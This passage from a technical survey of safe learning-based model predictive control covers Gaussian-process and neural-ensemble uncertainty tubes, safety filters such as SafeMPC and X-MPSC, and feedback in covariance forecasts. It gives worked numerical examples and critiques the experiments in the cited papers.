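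The 2024 method recovers the true range of outcomes only as the number of sampled functions goes to infinity. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, prove a guarantee for a finite number. If each sample has probability p of staying within ε of the true function at every input, all N samples miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one is very likely to be close when N is large enough. The proof derives a lower bound on p from the data, the kernel and a known limit on the true function's complexity. It does not assume that the true function is a random draw from the GP.

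The planner surrounds each simulated trajectory with a tube to cover the remaining error. If noise is at most w̄ and one step of the true system multiplies distances by at most L, the tube's radius after k steps is proportional to

(ε + w̄)(1 + L + … + L^(k−1))

This is the sum from the worked example, with the leftover error ε in place of the full model error. A smaller ε narrows the tube but requires more functions. For a simulated pendulum, ε = 0.002 required 70 functions, which corresponds to p of about 10%. For the tightest forecast of a simulated car, Prajapat and colleagues used 20 million functions, which corresponds to about one chance in four million per draw. They estimated these probabilities by sampling instead of using the proven lower bound, so the guarantees in the examples depend on how accurate those estimates are.

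If L is above 1, the tubes still grow exponentially. In the 2025 paper, Prajapat and colleagues therefore add the feedback law u = Kx + v and measure distance in a way that suits this feedback. This gave L = 0.96 for the pendulum, so the sum cannot exceed 25. For the car, L was 1.0016, and the sum reaches about 53 after the forecast's 51 steps.

The controller also discards functions that are inconsistent with new measurements, so that a feasible plan remains available. After each step, it simulates the rest of the old plan again with each function, starting from the measured state. If a function's new trajectory differs from its old one by more than the leftover error could cause, that function cannot be the close one. If the first planning problem has a solution and the planner has a suitable terminal safe set, the controller keeps finding feasible plans and satisfies the constraints with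 the chosen probability.

In the pendulum simulation, the controller brought the pendulum upright without breaking the limits. But each optimiser iteration took about 105 milliseconds and the model's time step was 15 milliseconds, so the controller was about seven times too slow to run a real pendulum at that rate.

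## Safe exploration of a pendulum and a cart-pole with ellipsoidal tubes

A controller that starts with little data has to visit unfamiliar states to improve its model, and its predictions are least reliable in those states. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, a controller designed for this situation. Like the controllers in the last section, SafeMPC adds a Gaussian process (GP) correction to a known model, but it carries forward a set that should contain every state the system could reach, instead of a mean and covariance. It visits unfamiliar states only if it has a plan for returning to a known safe region. In 2019, Koller and colleagues extended the design to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns to perform a task well by trying it repeatedly.

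### One step of the tube

The system follows x(next) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the known model and g is its unknown error. There is no random disturbance. The sets in the tube are ellipsoids. The ellipsoid E(z, Q) has its centre at z and contains every x for which

(x − z)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − z) ≤ 1

The *shape matrix* Q sets the ellipsoid's size and orientation, and the square root of each diagonal entry is the ellipsoid's half-width in the corresponding state variable. Ellipsoids are convenient because a linear map A turns one with shape Q into another with shape AQAᵀ.

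Suppose the state lies somewhere in E(z, Q) and the controller applies a fixed action v. The planner linearises h at the centre and treats g as a constant, equal to the GP's mean there. This moves the centre to h(z, v) + μ(z, v) and changes the shape to AQAᵀ. The real next state can differ from this approximation, in each state variable, by at most

d = βσ + ½L_∇h r² + L_g r

Here r is the largest distance from the centre to any point in the ellipsoid. The first term covers the GP's error at the centre; σ is the GP's standard deviation, and β is the number of standard deviations the planner allows for. The second covers the curvature of h, whose derivatives change at a rate of at most L_∇h. The last covers the change in g, whose Lipschitz constant is L_g, between the centre and the real state.

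These bounds form a box around the approximate next state. With n state variables, an ellipsoid with shape matrix n·diag(d₁², …, dₙ²) contains the box. (Both SafeMPC papers print √n times the unsquared half-widths, apparently a slip, since the resulting ellipsoid does not always contain the box.)

The next state is therefore a point from one ellipsoid plus a point from another. The set of all such sums is usually not an ellipsoid, so the planner encloses it in one:

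E(z₁, Q₁) + E(z₂, Q₂) ⊂ E(z₁ + z₂, (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂)

This holds for any c > 0. The choice c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂) gives the enclosure the smallest trace, which is the sum of its squared half-widths. The square root of that trace is the sum of the square roots of tr Q₁ and tr Q₂, just as the two terms add in the recursion s(next) = |λ|s + d from the worked example. With one state variable, this choice of c makes the enclosure exact.

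### What feedback shrinks and what it enlarges

These ellipsoids can grow quickly under a fixed list of actions, so Koller and colleagues use the affine feedback law u = v + K(x − z), where z is the centre of the current ellipsoid. The matrix A + BK replaces A, so the first ellipsoid has the shape (A + BK)Q(A + BK)ᵀ.

The feedback law also enlarges the second ellipsoid, because the action now varies with the state and the real state and action can be further from the point where the planner linearised the model. The distance r becomes the largest value of √(|x − z|² + |K(x − z)|²), and this larger r increases both the curvature term and the L_g term. The term Lu|K| had the same effect in the worked example.

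The double integrator from the section on linear tubes shows both effects. Its action changes position and velocity equally, and its LQR gain is −0.42 for position and −0.82 for velocity. Suppose the state lies in a circle of radius 0.2, βσ is 0.02 for each state variable and L_g is 0.2. The known model is linear, so the curvature term is zero.

| | K = 0 | LQR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid after the linear map, half-widths in position and velocity | 0.283, 0.200 | 0.121, 0.091 |
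| Largest distance r | 0.200 | 0.272 |
| Error bound d | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Next ellipsoid, half-widths in position and velocity | 0.368, 0.286 | 0.227, 0.197 |

With K = 0, for example, Q₁ has diagonal entries 0.08 and 0.04. Both diagonal entries of Q₂ are 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072, and c is √(0.12/0.0144) = 2.89. The first diagonal entry of the new shape matrix is 1.35 × 0.08 + 3.89 × 0.0072 = 0.136, and its square root, 0.368, is the position half-width.

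The gain cuts the half-widths of the mapped ellipsoid by more than half and raises the error bound by about a quarter. Adding the mapped ellipsoid and the box directly would give half-widths of 0.196 and 0.166, both smaller than the original 0.2. The two enclosing ellipsoids raise these to 0.227 and 0.197, so the forecast position range grows, although it would shrink under direct addition.

If the planner starts from an exactly known state and σ stays the same, the position half-width after five steps is 0.59 with fixed actions, and it grows by a factor of 1.8 in the last step. With feedback, it is 0.12 after five steps and eventually levels off at about 0.25. If L_g were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the tube would grow without limit even with this feedback.

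Once the GP has learned how g varies, the L_g term is larger than necessary, because the planner still allows for every slope up to L_g. The 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues therefore offers a second version that also linearises the GP's mean. The learned slope then becomes part of the linear map, and the error bound for fixed actions is β(σ + L_σ r) + ½(L_∇h + L_∇μ)r². The constants L_σ and L_∇μ limit how fast the GP's standard deviation and the slope of its mean can change. Engineers can estimate both from the fitted GP, whereas L_g is a property of the unknown function g.

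### A plan for getting back

At every time step, the planner looks for actions v₀ to v(T−1) that return the system to the safe region within T steps. Each ellipsoid must satisfy the state limits, and the last must lie inside the safe region, which serves as the terminal safe set. A limit aᵀx ≤ b becomes

aᵀz + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

where the square root is the ellipsoid's extent in the direction of the limit. For limits on the action, the planner uses v and KQKᵀ in place of z and Q. In the numerical step above, this reserves 0.18 of the action for corrections.

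The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies every limit at all times, however long it runs. This is a stronger guarantee than a chance constraint for each time step. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The GP's confidence intervals contain g at all the points where the planner relies on them, jointly over the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ.
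- The planner has valid Lipschitz constants.
- Engineers know a safe region and a backup controller, and the system starts in that region. In the 2018 paper, the backup controller has to keep the system inside the region. In the 2019 paper, the system may leave the region as long as it never breaks a limit under the backup controller.
- The controller knows the current state exactly.

The first assumption holds if the complexity of g, as measured by the GP's kernel, is at most a known limit B_g, and β equals B_g + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). Here λ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information about g that the given number of measurements could provide. Exact values of γ are very hard to compute, but good upper estimates exist.

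In the linear tube scheme, the remainder of the old plan plus one backup action always solves the next planning problem. SafeMPC has no such guarantee, because the new last ellipsoid may not fit inside the safe region, so it stores the old plan. If the optimiser finds no new plan, the controller applies the next affine law from the stored one, and it switches to the backup controller once it has used all the stored laws. The stored plan's tube still contains the real trajectory and ends in the safe region, so the system remains safe until the optimiser finds another plan.

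A new plan starts at the measured state, so its feedback affects only the forecast. During the fallback, however, the state x will usually differ from the planned centre z, and the controller applies the correction K(x − z) to the real system. The narrower tube is valid for planning only because the controller will make these corrections when needed.

### Exploring with a pendulum

Both papers test SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of 0.5 metres. The known model is linear, ignores friction and uses too low a mass. The motor is too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The papers give the torque limit as 1 without a unit, but it cannot be 1 newton-metre, which would be enough to hold this pendulum at any angle. The state is unconstrained, so only the requirement to return to the safe region keeps the pendulum from falling.

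The GP started with 25 measurements from the safe region. In the first experiment, the controller could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. It chose the pair of state and action with the largest predicted uncertainty among those from which it could still plan a safe return. It repeated this 300 times for each horizon from 1 to 5.

With a horizon of 1, the controller could go only one step outside the safe region and soon gained little new information. A horizon of 4 let it explore much more widely. With a horizon of 5, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region, so the controller explored more cautiously. Short horizons yielded more information at first, but longer ones yielded more once the GP had enough data to narrow the tube.

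A second experiment ran for 200 steps without resetting the pendulum. After 50 steps, horizons of 3 and 4 had yielded similar amounts of information, but after 200 steps a horizon of 4 had yielded clearly more. A horizon of 5 was again slightly worse. Koller and colleagues suggest adapting the horizon during operation, for example by lengthening it when it stops yielding new information.

These planners already included feedback, yet the tube became a hindrance after only five steps. The gain K was fixed in advance, and the experiments do not show how much further the controller could have planned with a better gain or a tighter bound. No run used K = 0, so the experiments also cannot show how much the feedback helped. The 2019 paper reports that feedback improves performance significantly in practice but gives no figures.

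### Moving a cart without dropping its pole

A return plan of four steps is too short for most tasks. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but must look further ahead to judge how the line through one bend affects the speed after it. SafeMPC can therefore make two plans that share their first action. The *safety plan* returns the system to the safe region within T steps. The *performance plan* covers H steps and minimises the cost predicted with a Gaussian forecast like those in the last section.

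Koller and colleagues considered a simpler arrangement, in which the controller picks the best action for the task and then replaces it with the nearest safe one. They give an example where this fails. The system's state is a whole number that starts at 0 and can stay the same or change by 1 at each step. The reward is 2 at −1 and 1 at +1, but negative numbers are forbidden. The best action for the task is to move to −1 and the nearest safe one is to stay at 0, so the system never moves, although moving to +1 would be safe and earn a reward. Optimising the two plans together avoids this.

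They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail from −2 to a target at 2.6. The rail ends at 3.0, which leaves little room to overshoot, and the pole must stay within 90 degrees of upright. The controller started with no data, made eight attempts of 50 steps each, and updated its GP after each one. They repeated the whole procedure six times.

The comparison controller used only the performance plan, with chance constraints like those of Hewing and colleagues. SafeMPC used the same kind of performance plan along with a two-step safety plan. Failures are counted across all attempts, while the cost is the average over successful final attempts.

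| Steps in performance plan | Chance constraints, failures | Chance constraints, cost | SafeMPC, failures | SafeMPC, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

Each failure rate comes from 48 attempts, so the comparison controller's rates correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures. If the attempts were independent, 48 successes in 48 attempts would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

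The cost is the summed squared distance to the target. The paper's definition multiplies this sum by 0.1, but the table's values must have been calculated without this factor, because with it even a cart at the far end of the rail would score only about 810. Without the factor, a cart that never moved would score 1,079. SafeMPC with the shortest performance plan may therefore have avoided failure by hardly approaching the target. With the longest plan, it never failed, and its cost was only 7% higher than the comparison controller's.

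The last row is good evidence for the whole SafeMPC design but does not show which part prevented the failures. The comparison controller had no terminal safe region and no stored plan to fall back on. According to Koller and colleagues, its short plans did not account for dangers further ahead, and the optimiser often found no solution when the plans were long. A terminal region and a fallback plan might have fixed both problems even with a Gaussian forecast. A fairer test would have included both features in both controllers.

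The experiment also provides little evidence about feedback, because the safety plan had only two steps. The first ellipsoid is predicted from a known state, so it does not depend on the feedback gain K. The gain affects only the second ellipsoid, and two steps are too few for uncertainty to build up in the way that feedback is meant to prevent.

The experiments did not meet the conditions of the theorem either. Both papers set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. If the GP's distribution is right, an interval of two standard deviations on each side of the mean contains the true value 95.4% of the time. The cart-pole has four state variables with separate GPs, so all four intervals contain the true values at a given point only about 83% of the time. The wide allowances elsewhere in the tube probably made up for some of this.

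In the 2019 paper, Koller and colleagues also gave the backup controller an advantage by computing it from the true system, linearised around the upright position. They took the pendulum's safe region from the true region in which that controller works. An engineer who did not know the system would have to find the controller and the region in some other way. In the 2018 paper, they computed the pendulum's backup controller from the inaccurate known model, which is closer to a real application, but they still used the true region.

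### Tighter tubes

Scampicchio and colleagues describe SafeMPC's method as rigorous and practical to compute, but too conservative. They attribute this to the repeated use of enclosing ellipsoids and to global Lipschitz constants, which must allow for the steepest part of g even where g is nearly flat.

Prajapat and colleagues point to another cause. SafeMPC takes the worst case the GP allows separately at each step, even though g is the same function at every step. The tube therefore has to cover sequences of errors that no single function could produce. Their method, described in the last section, samples whole functions, which avoids this except for a small remaining error.

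Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, keep a single worst-case tube but use a control contraction metric, as Higuchi and Sato do, instead of linearising along each plan. The metric has to make neighbouring trajectories converge at some rate ρ for every allowed slope of g. The planner then needs only one number, δ, for the size of the tube, which changes over time at the rate

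−(ρ − L_G)δ + G_M w + E_M

Here w is βσ at the planned state, G_M converts it into the tube's measure of distance, and E_M accounts for outside disturbances. The constant L_G bounds how much g varies inside the tube. If ρ exceeds L_G and w is bounded, the tube stays bounded. In this model, g depends on the state but not on the action, so unlike in SafeMPC, corrections do not enlarge the model error.

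They compared the two tubes on a simulated quadrotor flying over a hill, where the air cushion near the ground produces an unknown force. The planner planned 7.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.15 seconds. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially as linearisation errors accumulated and diverged numerically after about 1 second, or seven steps, while the contraction-based tube remained bounded.

Unlike SafeMPC, the controller also guarantees that a feasible plan always remains, even when it updates the GP during flight. An updated GP can have a different mean, so its interval may extend beyond the old one and make a previously safe plan look unsafe. Dubied and colleagues therefore keep several earlier GPs and use only the range where their intervals all overlap, which can never widen. With these updates, the quadrotor reached its target region 6% sooner and at 9% lower cost than with a fixed GP.

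For some systems, engineers may find no suitable metric. In the quadrotor example, preparation took 5.5 minutes. Each optimiser iteration then took 51 milliseconds, or 89 with GP updates, so only one or two would fit into a time step, but the simulation allowed up to 50. The guarantees also depend on β, which Dubied and colleagues assumed to be 3, and on the limits on the slope of g, which they obtained from the true function.

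Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, keep SafeMPC's ellipsoids and its formula for enclosing their sum, but replace the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, which can learn from much larger datasets. The method restricts plans to regions where the networks' predictions are similar, and assumes that the average prediction has no significant bias there. This removes the need for the L_g term, but the linearisation error remains. The bound on that error depends on the size of both the ellipsoid and the corrections, KQKᵀ, so a stronger gain still helps only if it shrinks the ellipsoid by more than it enlarges the corrections.

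## Certifying a reinforcement learner's actions with an ensemble of networks

SafeMPC plans for the task and for safety together, whereas a *predictive safety filter* leaves the task to a separate learning agent and only checks the actions it proposes. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) described such a filter for linear systems in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. The filter searches for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, so it passes the proposed action unchanged whenever a safe plan can begin with it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends the method to nonlinear systems, using a probabilistic model learned from data.

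*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents X-MPSC, a filter of this kind that uses neural networks and needs no equations of motion. It first trains the networks on recordings of a safe controller that performs the task poorly, then keeps retraining them on what the agent does.

### Five tubes under one plan

X-MPSC uses an ensemble of five networks. Each predicts a mean next state m(x, u) and a covariance matrix Σ(x, u), which contains a variance for each state variable. When the agent proposes an action u_RL, the filter chooses planned actions v₀ to v(N−1) that minimise

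‖u_RL − v₀‖²

For every network, the plan has to meet five conditions:

1. The tube starts at the measured state with zero width.
2. Each later ellipsoid follows from the previous one as in SafeMPC, except that the filter linearises the network's mean prediction m and adds an ellipsoid with shape Σ(z, v) in place of SafeMPC's error bound.
3. Each planned action stays within the action limits after the filter has subtracted the reserve for corrections, an ellipsoid with shape KQKᵀ.
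4. Every ellipsoid lies within the state limits.
5. The last ellipsoid lies in the terminal safe set.

All five networks receive the same planned actions but predict different states, so the tubes start together and then separate. Suppose a state must stay below 1. One network predicts 0.5 with a half-width of 0.3, and another predicts 0.8 with the same half-width. The second tube reaches 1.1, so the filter must reject the plan even if the other four tubes stay below 1. It can't discard the second network, because nobody knows which of the five is closest to the truth. The limits are linear inequalities, so if all five ellipsoids satisfy them, a real state that lies between two of the ellipsoids does too.

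The reserve in the third condition depends on the largest correction that any of the five tubes requires. For a pendulum with one action and both entries of K equal to 0.5, half-widths of 0.1 in angle and 0.2 in angular speed require a reserve of 0.5 × √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.11, if the two deviations are uncorrelated. The motor's limit is 1, so the plan may use up to 0.89.

If the optimiser finds no plan, the controller continues with the stored one, as SafeMPC does. After N failures in a row, it replaces the hard limits with heavy penalties.

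### Four simulated tasks

| Task | State variables | Actions | Main limits | Horizons tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 2 | 1 | Angle and speed | 5, 7, 9 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | Pole within 12°, cart within 2.4 of the centre | 5, 7 |
| Reach a point with a two-link arm | 8 | 2 | Tip of the arm within 0.5 on each axis | 4, 7 |
| Fly a drone to a height of 1 metre | 12 | 4 | Body angle | 4, 5 |

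Gronauer and colleagues collected 8,000 safe samples for each task, which would take 160 seconds on a robot sampling 50 times per second. They compared X-MPSC with five other methods for safe reinforcement learning: constrained policy optimisation, a safety layer, safety Q-functions, Lyapunov barrier policy optimisation and a penalty method called Lag-TRPO. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with each method using the best settings found in a coarse search.

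X-MPSC broke the limits much less often than most of the alternatives. Only the safety layer did about as well, and only on the drone. Lag-TRPO earned the highest final reward. The agent's final reward with X-MPSC was somewhat lower, and the gap was widest on the pendulum and the arm.

The largest improvement came from adding a rough physical model to the networks. Its parameters were wrong by 20%, but it still cut violations by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone. The reward rose substantially on the pendulum and did not fall on the drone. As with the race car's GP, the networks then had to learn only what the physical model left out.

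On every task except the arm, the optimiser failed to find a plan in 0% to 2% of time steps, depending on the task and seed. On the arm, the worst case was about 39%. At that rate the agent relies on old plans or soft limits much of the time, and the safety argument for soft limits no longer holds.

On the pendulum, Gronauer and colleagues also tried 54 combinations of settings. Larger ensembles led to fewer violations. Longer horizons let the agent learn faster but led to more violations, which should not happen if the tubes contain the real trajectory. This is probably because a longer plan lets the agent go further from the terminal set, into states where the networks have less data.

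Computing time limits both the horizon and the number of networks. In a separate timing test on the pendulum, computing a plan took 0.12 seconds with a horizon of 3, 0.68 seconds with 5 and 7.6 seconds with 9. With a horizon of 5, going from one network to ten raised the time from 0.09 to 1.9 seconds. A robot running at 50 steps per second has 0.02 seconds per step. The networks were also tiny, with at most 20 neurons in each hidden layer.

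### A gain of 0.5 everywhere

The paper requires the gain K to stabilize the error system. Gronauer and colleagues tuned K by hand and set every entry to 0.5 in all four tasks. They expected that tuning it for each task would reduce violations, but did not test this. Readers can use the equations of motion in their appendix to check whether the chosen gain stabilizes the error system.

For the pendulum near upright, let e be the deviation in angle, e′ its rate of change and e″ its acceleration. With mass m, length l, friction b and gravity g, the law u = v + K(x − z) gives

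ml²e″ = (mgl + 0.5)e + (0.5 − b)e′

Gravity already pushes the pendulum away from upright, and a correction with positive gain pushes it the same way, making the system more unstable. The software might define the deviation with the opposite sign, which would make the effective gain −0.5. That would stabilise the pendulum only if mgl were below 0.5, in which case the motor could lift the pendulum without swinging it first.

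How much this matters depends on the pendulum's mass and length, which the paper does not give. The table shows how much the fastest-growing deviation increases over nine 0.02-second steps for two frictionless pendulums near upright. The lighter one has the dimensions of the SafeMPC pendulum.

| Pendulum | K = 0 | Entries of +0.5 | Entries of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, 1 m | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
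| 0.15 kg, 0.5 m | 2.2 | 12 | 1.1 |

The gain hardly changes the tube for the heavy pendulum, but a gain with the wrong sign would make the forecast for the light one many times too wide.

On the cart-pole, neither sign works. To keep the pole upright, the push per radian of tilt must exceed the combined weight of the cart and pole, which is 9.8 newtons for a total of one kilogram. The gain supplies 0.5, so it would be too weak for anything heavier than about 50 grams. (The printed equations describe a hanging pole at the angle that the paper calls upright, but correcting this does not rescue the gain.)

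For the arm and the drone, all the entries are equal, so every action receives the same correction, half the sum of all the deviations. If a hovering drone is 0.1 metres too high and 0.1 metres too far back, the sum is zero, so the feedback does nothing and the deviation remains, whatever the sign of the entries. The same happens with the arm at rest when the errors in its two joint angles cancel.

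Under the conditions checked here, the printed gain does not stabilise the error system in any of the four tasks. This alone does not make the filter unsafe, because the tube still describes what the controller would do if it applied that gain. A poor gain makes the tube wider than necessary, but the short horizons limit how much it widens.

As in SafeMPC, the gain acts on the real system only while the controller follows a stored plan. The X-MPSC paper writes this correction as K(x − z) with a single z, but the plan has five centres and the paper doesn't specify which one to use. Whichever centre the controller uses, the other four tubes are based on slightly different actions from the ones it applies.

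The experiments therefore show that a filter with tubes can prevent many violations, but they provide little evidence about the effect of feedback, because no run used K = 0 or a gain designed for the task. The masses, the lengths and the sign convention in the software also remain unresolved.

Frauenknecht and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They reran X-MPSC on versions of three of the tasks and compared it with UPSi, their ensemble filter from the last section. Their theory includes a feedback gain, but they set K to zero in these experiments, with horizons of 10 steps on the pendulum, 15 on the cart-pole and 9 on the drone. UPSi had fewer violations on all three tasks and failed to find a plan less often:

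| Task | Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | Steps without a plan, UPSi |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% |
| Cart-pole | 7.15% | 0.75% |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% |

A filter with fixed actions in its forecast thus did better than one with a poorly chosen gain. But the two filters differ in several other ways, and UPSi changed the agent's actions more often, so K may have had little effect on the result. Frauenknecht and colleagues still recommend feedback for long horizons.

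### What the tubes leave out

Unlike SafeMPC, X-MPSC does not enlarge its ellipsoids to account for linearisation error, so a tube can be too thin even if the network is perfect.

The ellipsoids also start out small, because the method as printed uses the network's covariance directly as a shape matrix, which gives an ellipsoid of one standard deviation. For a Gaussian prediction, the first such ellipsoid contains the true next state 39% of the time with two state variables, 9% with four, 0.2% with eight and about 0.001% with twelve. Later ellipsoids cover more, because the enclosure formula adds widths directly while independent errors partly cancel. Using five tubes also increases coverage, but the method doesn't set the coverage to a chosen level.

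The safety argument avoids both problems by assuming that the ensemble is accurate enough for the real state to lie, at every step of the plan, in at least one of the five ellipsoids or between them. Under this assumption, the argument is the same as for SafeMPC. Gronauer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is very strong, since a network can be accurate only where it has data.

The terminal set is a second weak point. It has to lie inside the region from which the system can stay safe. In practice, X-MPSC uses the *convex hull* of the states from which the optimiser has found a plan, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. A state between two safe states need not be safe, and the paper calls this hull an outer approximation. To reduce the risk, the filter uses the hull from 5 to 20 training rounds earlier. Longer delays led to fewer violations and lower rewards.

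Frauenknecht and colleagues call X-MPSC's tubes heuristic. UPSi's theory adds a bound on the linearisation error and multiplies the covariance by a factor that sets the coverage. They tested the resulting tube on a cart-pole with a stabilising LQR gain, and it contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. Without the linearisation bound, it still contained the great majority. However, this test used a very accurate network and known values for the constants in the bound. In their learning experiments, they dropped the linearisation term and chose factors that cover 70% of the predicted distribution for the pendulum, 95% for the cart-pole and only 40% for the drone.

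### Whether the spread matches the error

The width of each tube in X-MPSC comes from one network's estimate of the noise. Errors due to lack of data appear mainly as differences between the centres of the five tubes. The filter therefore depends on the spread of the networks' predictions being about as large as their error.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this for a published ensemble of five predictors that models a four-legged robot. The spread identified the worse predictions well. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90 (1 would be a perfect ordering). But only 4.6% of the true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a correctly scaled Gaussian, so a tube of that width would almost never contain the robot's true state.

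This was partly because the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, so their differences could not build up along the rollout. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, which is closer to what X-MPSC does, coverage rose to 33%. X-MPSC's networks are also fully separate, whereas the robot's five predictors shared most of their layers, and its horizons are much shorter. These differences should help, but in every ensemble that Singh measured, even after one step, the error was larger than the spread implied. The data came from one robot with one gait.

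Multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each horizon corrected the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. The two-standard-deviation band matters more for a safety filter, because violations come from unusually large errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises the related problem that intervals with the right coverage on average can still fail in rare, dangerous situations.

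In unfamiliar states, disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict features of future images. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. It was only 0.027 with random actions, so disagreement then gave almost no information about which predictions were wrong. A learning agent tends to propose unfamiliar actions, particularly early in training.

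Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found one way this can happen in *Biased Dreams*. They studied models that compress camera images into a learned representation and predict how it changes. Rollouts that started from an unfamiliar state tended to drift back to familiar regions even when the real system did not, so the networks agreed on a wrong forecast. A comparison model predicted physical states, as X-MPSC's networks do. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions were unstable and disagreement was high, which a filter could at least detect.

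Several newer designs, including UPSi, use the ensemble's spread as a warning, which requires only that it rank errors correctly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a model with a learned representation and constrains the controller to avoid high disagreement within the ensemble. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2025) monitor an ensemble's predictions while the system runs. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar situation, the controller switches from the ensemble to a fallback based on reachable sets.

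## An off-road vehicle that corrects its open-loop uncertainty forecast

The ensembles in the last section often predicted too small a spread. A learned spread can also be about right for a fixed list of actions but too wide to plan with. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes this problem on a Polaris RZR, a full-size off-road vehicle that drives itself to GPS waypoints without a map. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues left the learned model unchanged and added a feedback gain to its forecast at run time.

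### Learning the spread over five seconds

The model predicts five seconds ahead in steps of 0.02 seconds. Physical equations for the engine, brakes, steering and tyres give a first estimate of the forces on the vehicle, a recurrent network corrects the estimate, and further equations turn the forces into motion. The full state has 16 variables, but the model carries a covariance matrix P for only four of them: the two position coordinates, the heading and the forward speed. At each step,

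P(next) = APAᵀ + QΔt

As in the error system, A comes from the derivatives of the model, which here is the physical model. A second network predicts Q, the new uncertainty. In the version on the vehicle, this network estimates the noise in a few physical quantities, such as steering angle and sideways velocity, and the physical equations convert it into noise in the four state variables. The forecast can therefore widen mostly sideways when the vehicle slides.

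The training loss compares the predicted spread with the actual error. For a single variable with error e and predicted standard deviation s, each step adds e²/(2s²) + ln s. If the error is 1, the step adds 0.5 for s = 1, 0.82 for s = 2 and 1.31 for s = 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the spread matches the typical error. Gibson and colleagues sum the loss over all 250 steps of a rollout. The covariance formula still treats errors at successive steps as independent, but if errors tend to repeat from step to step, the network can raise Q until the accumulated spread is wide enough.

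A whole-trajectory loss also needs only recorded states and actions. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-step Dynamics Modeling Framework For Autonomous Driving In Multiple Environments*, had used one to train a model that predicted only the mean state of the same vehicle. About 400,000 of the 650,000 recorded trajectories came from human drivers. The model's average position error was about 0.28 metres after one second, 1.8 metres after five and 5.0 metres after ten.

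### Why the forecast is too wide

The drivers in these recordings constantly corrected their course, but the model receives those corrections as inputs because they are part of the recorded actions. It therefore learns how far the vehicle may be from the prediction given one particular list of actions. Planning requires an estimate of how far the vehicle may stray while the planner keeps choosing new actions, which it does about 14 times a second, judging by the computing load that the 2026 paper reports.

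The recordings are also an imperfect guide to fixed actions. A driver countersteers because the vehicle has begun to slide, so the model can use a countersteer in the data as evidence that a slide is under way. The planner's candidate actions carry no such information, so the learned spread could even be too narrow for them.

Gibson and colleagues found that the open-loop spread often became too large towards the end of the horizon. The spread also tends to grow with speed, so planning with it would have ruled out fast driving and narrow gaps. The race car of Hewing and colleagues worked with K = 0, but it planned only 0.6 seconds ahead. *Data-Driven Sampling Based Stochastic MPC for Skid-Steer Mobile Robot Navigation* (Trivedi, Prajapati and colleagues, 2024) also uses an open-loop spread to keep the calculation simple, but its robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second.

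### Gains in the covariance update

The remedy replaces A in the covariance update with A + BK, where K has the opposite sign from the paper's K. Gibson and colleagues tune K by hand and take B from a simplified model in which the controls directly set the forward acceleration and the steering angle. They apply the gains only at run time, so training does not change. The predicted mean path does not change either, because the correction K(x − z) is zero on that path.

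A simplified steering example shows the size of the effect. A vehicle drives at 10 metres per second, or 0.2 metres per step. Let y be its sideways offset from the planned path, ψ its heading error in radians, and κ the correction to the curvature of its path. Then

y(next) = y + 0.2ψ

ψ(next) = ψ + 0.2κ + w

where w is an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.002 radians. With fixed steering κ is zero. With feedback, let κ = −0.01y − 0.2ψ, which puts both eigenvalues of A + BK at 0.98. The table gives the standard deviation of the offset.

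| Time ahead | Fixed steering | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.08 m | 0.04 m |
| 2 s | 0.23 m | 0.06 m |
| 5 s | 0.91 m | 0.07 m |

Suppose the path leads through a gap 50 metres ahead that leaves one metre free on each side. With fixed steering, a margin of two standard deviations is 1.8 metres, so the planner would reject the path. At 5 metres per second, with the same heading error per step, the margin five seconds ahead would be 0.91 metres, so the vehicle could approach at about that speed. With feedback, the margin is 0.14 metres, so the gap does not limit the speed.

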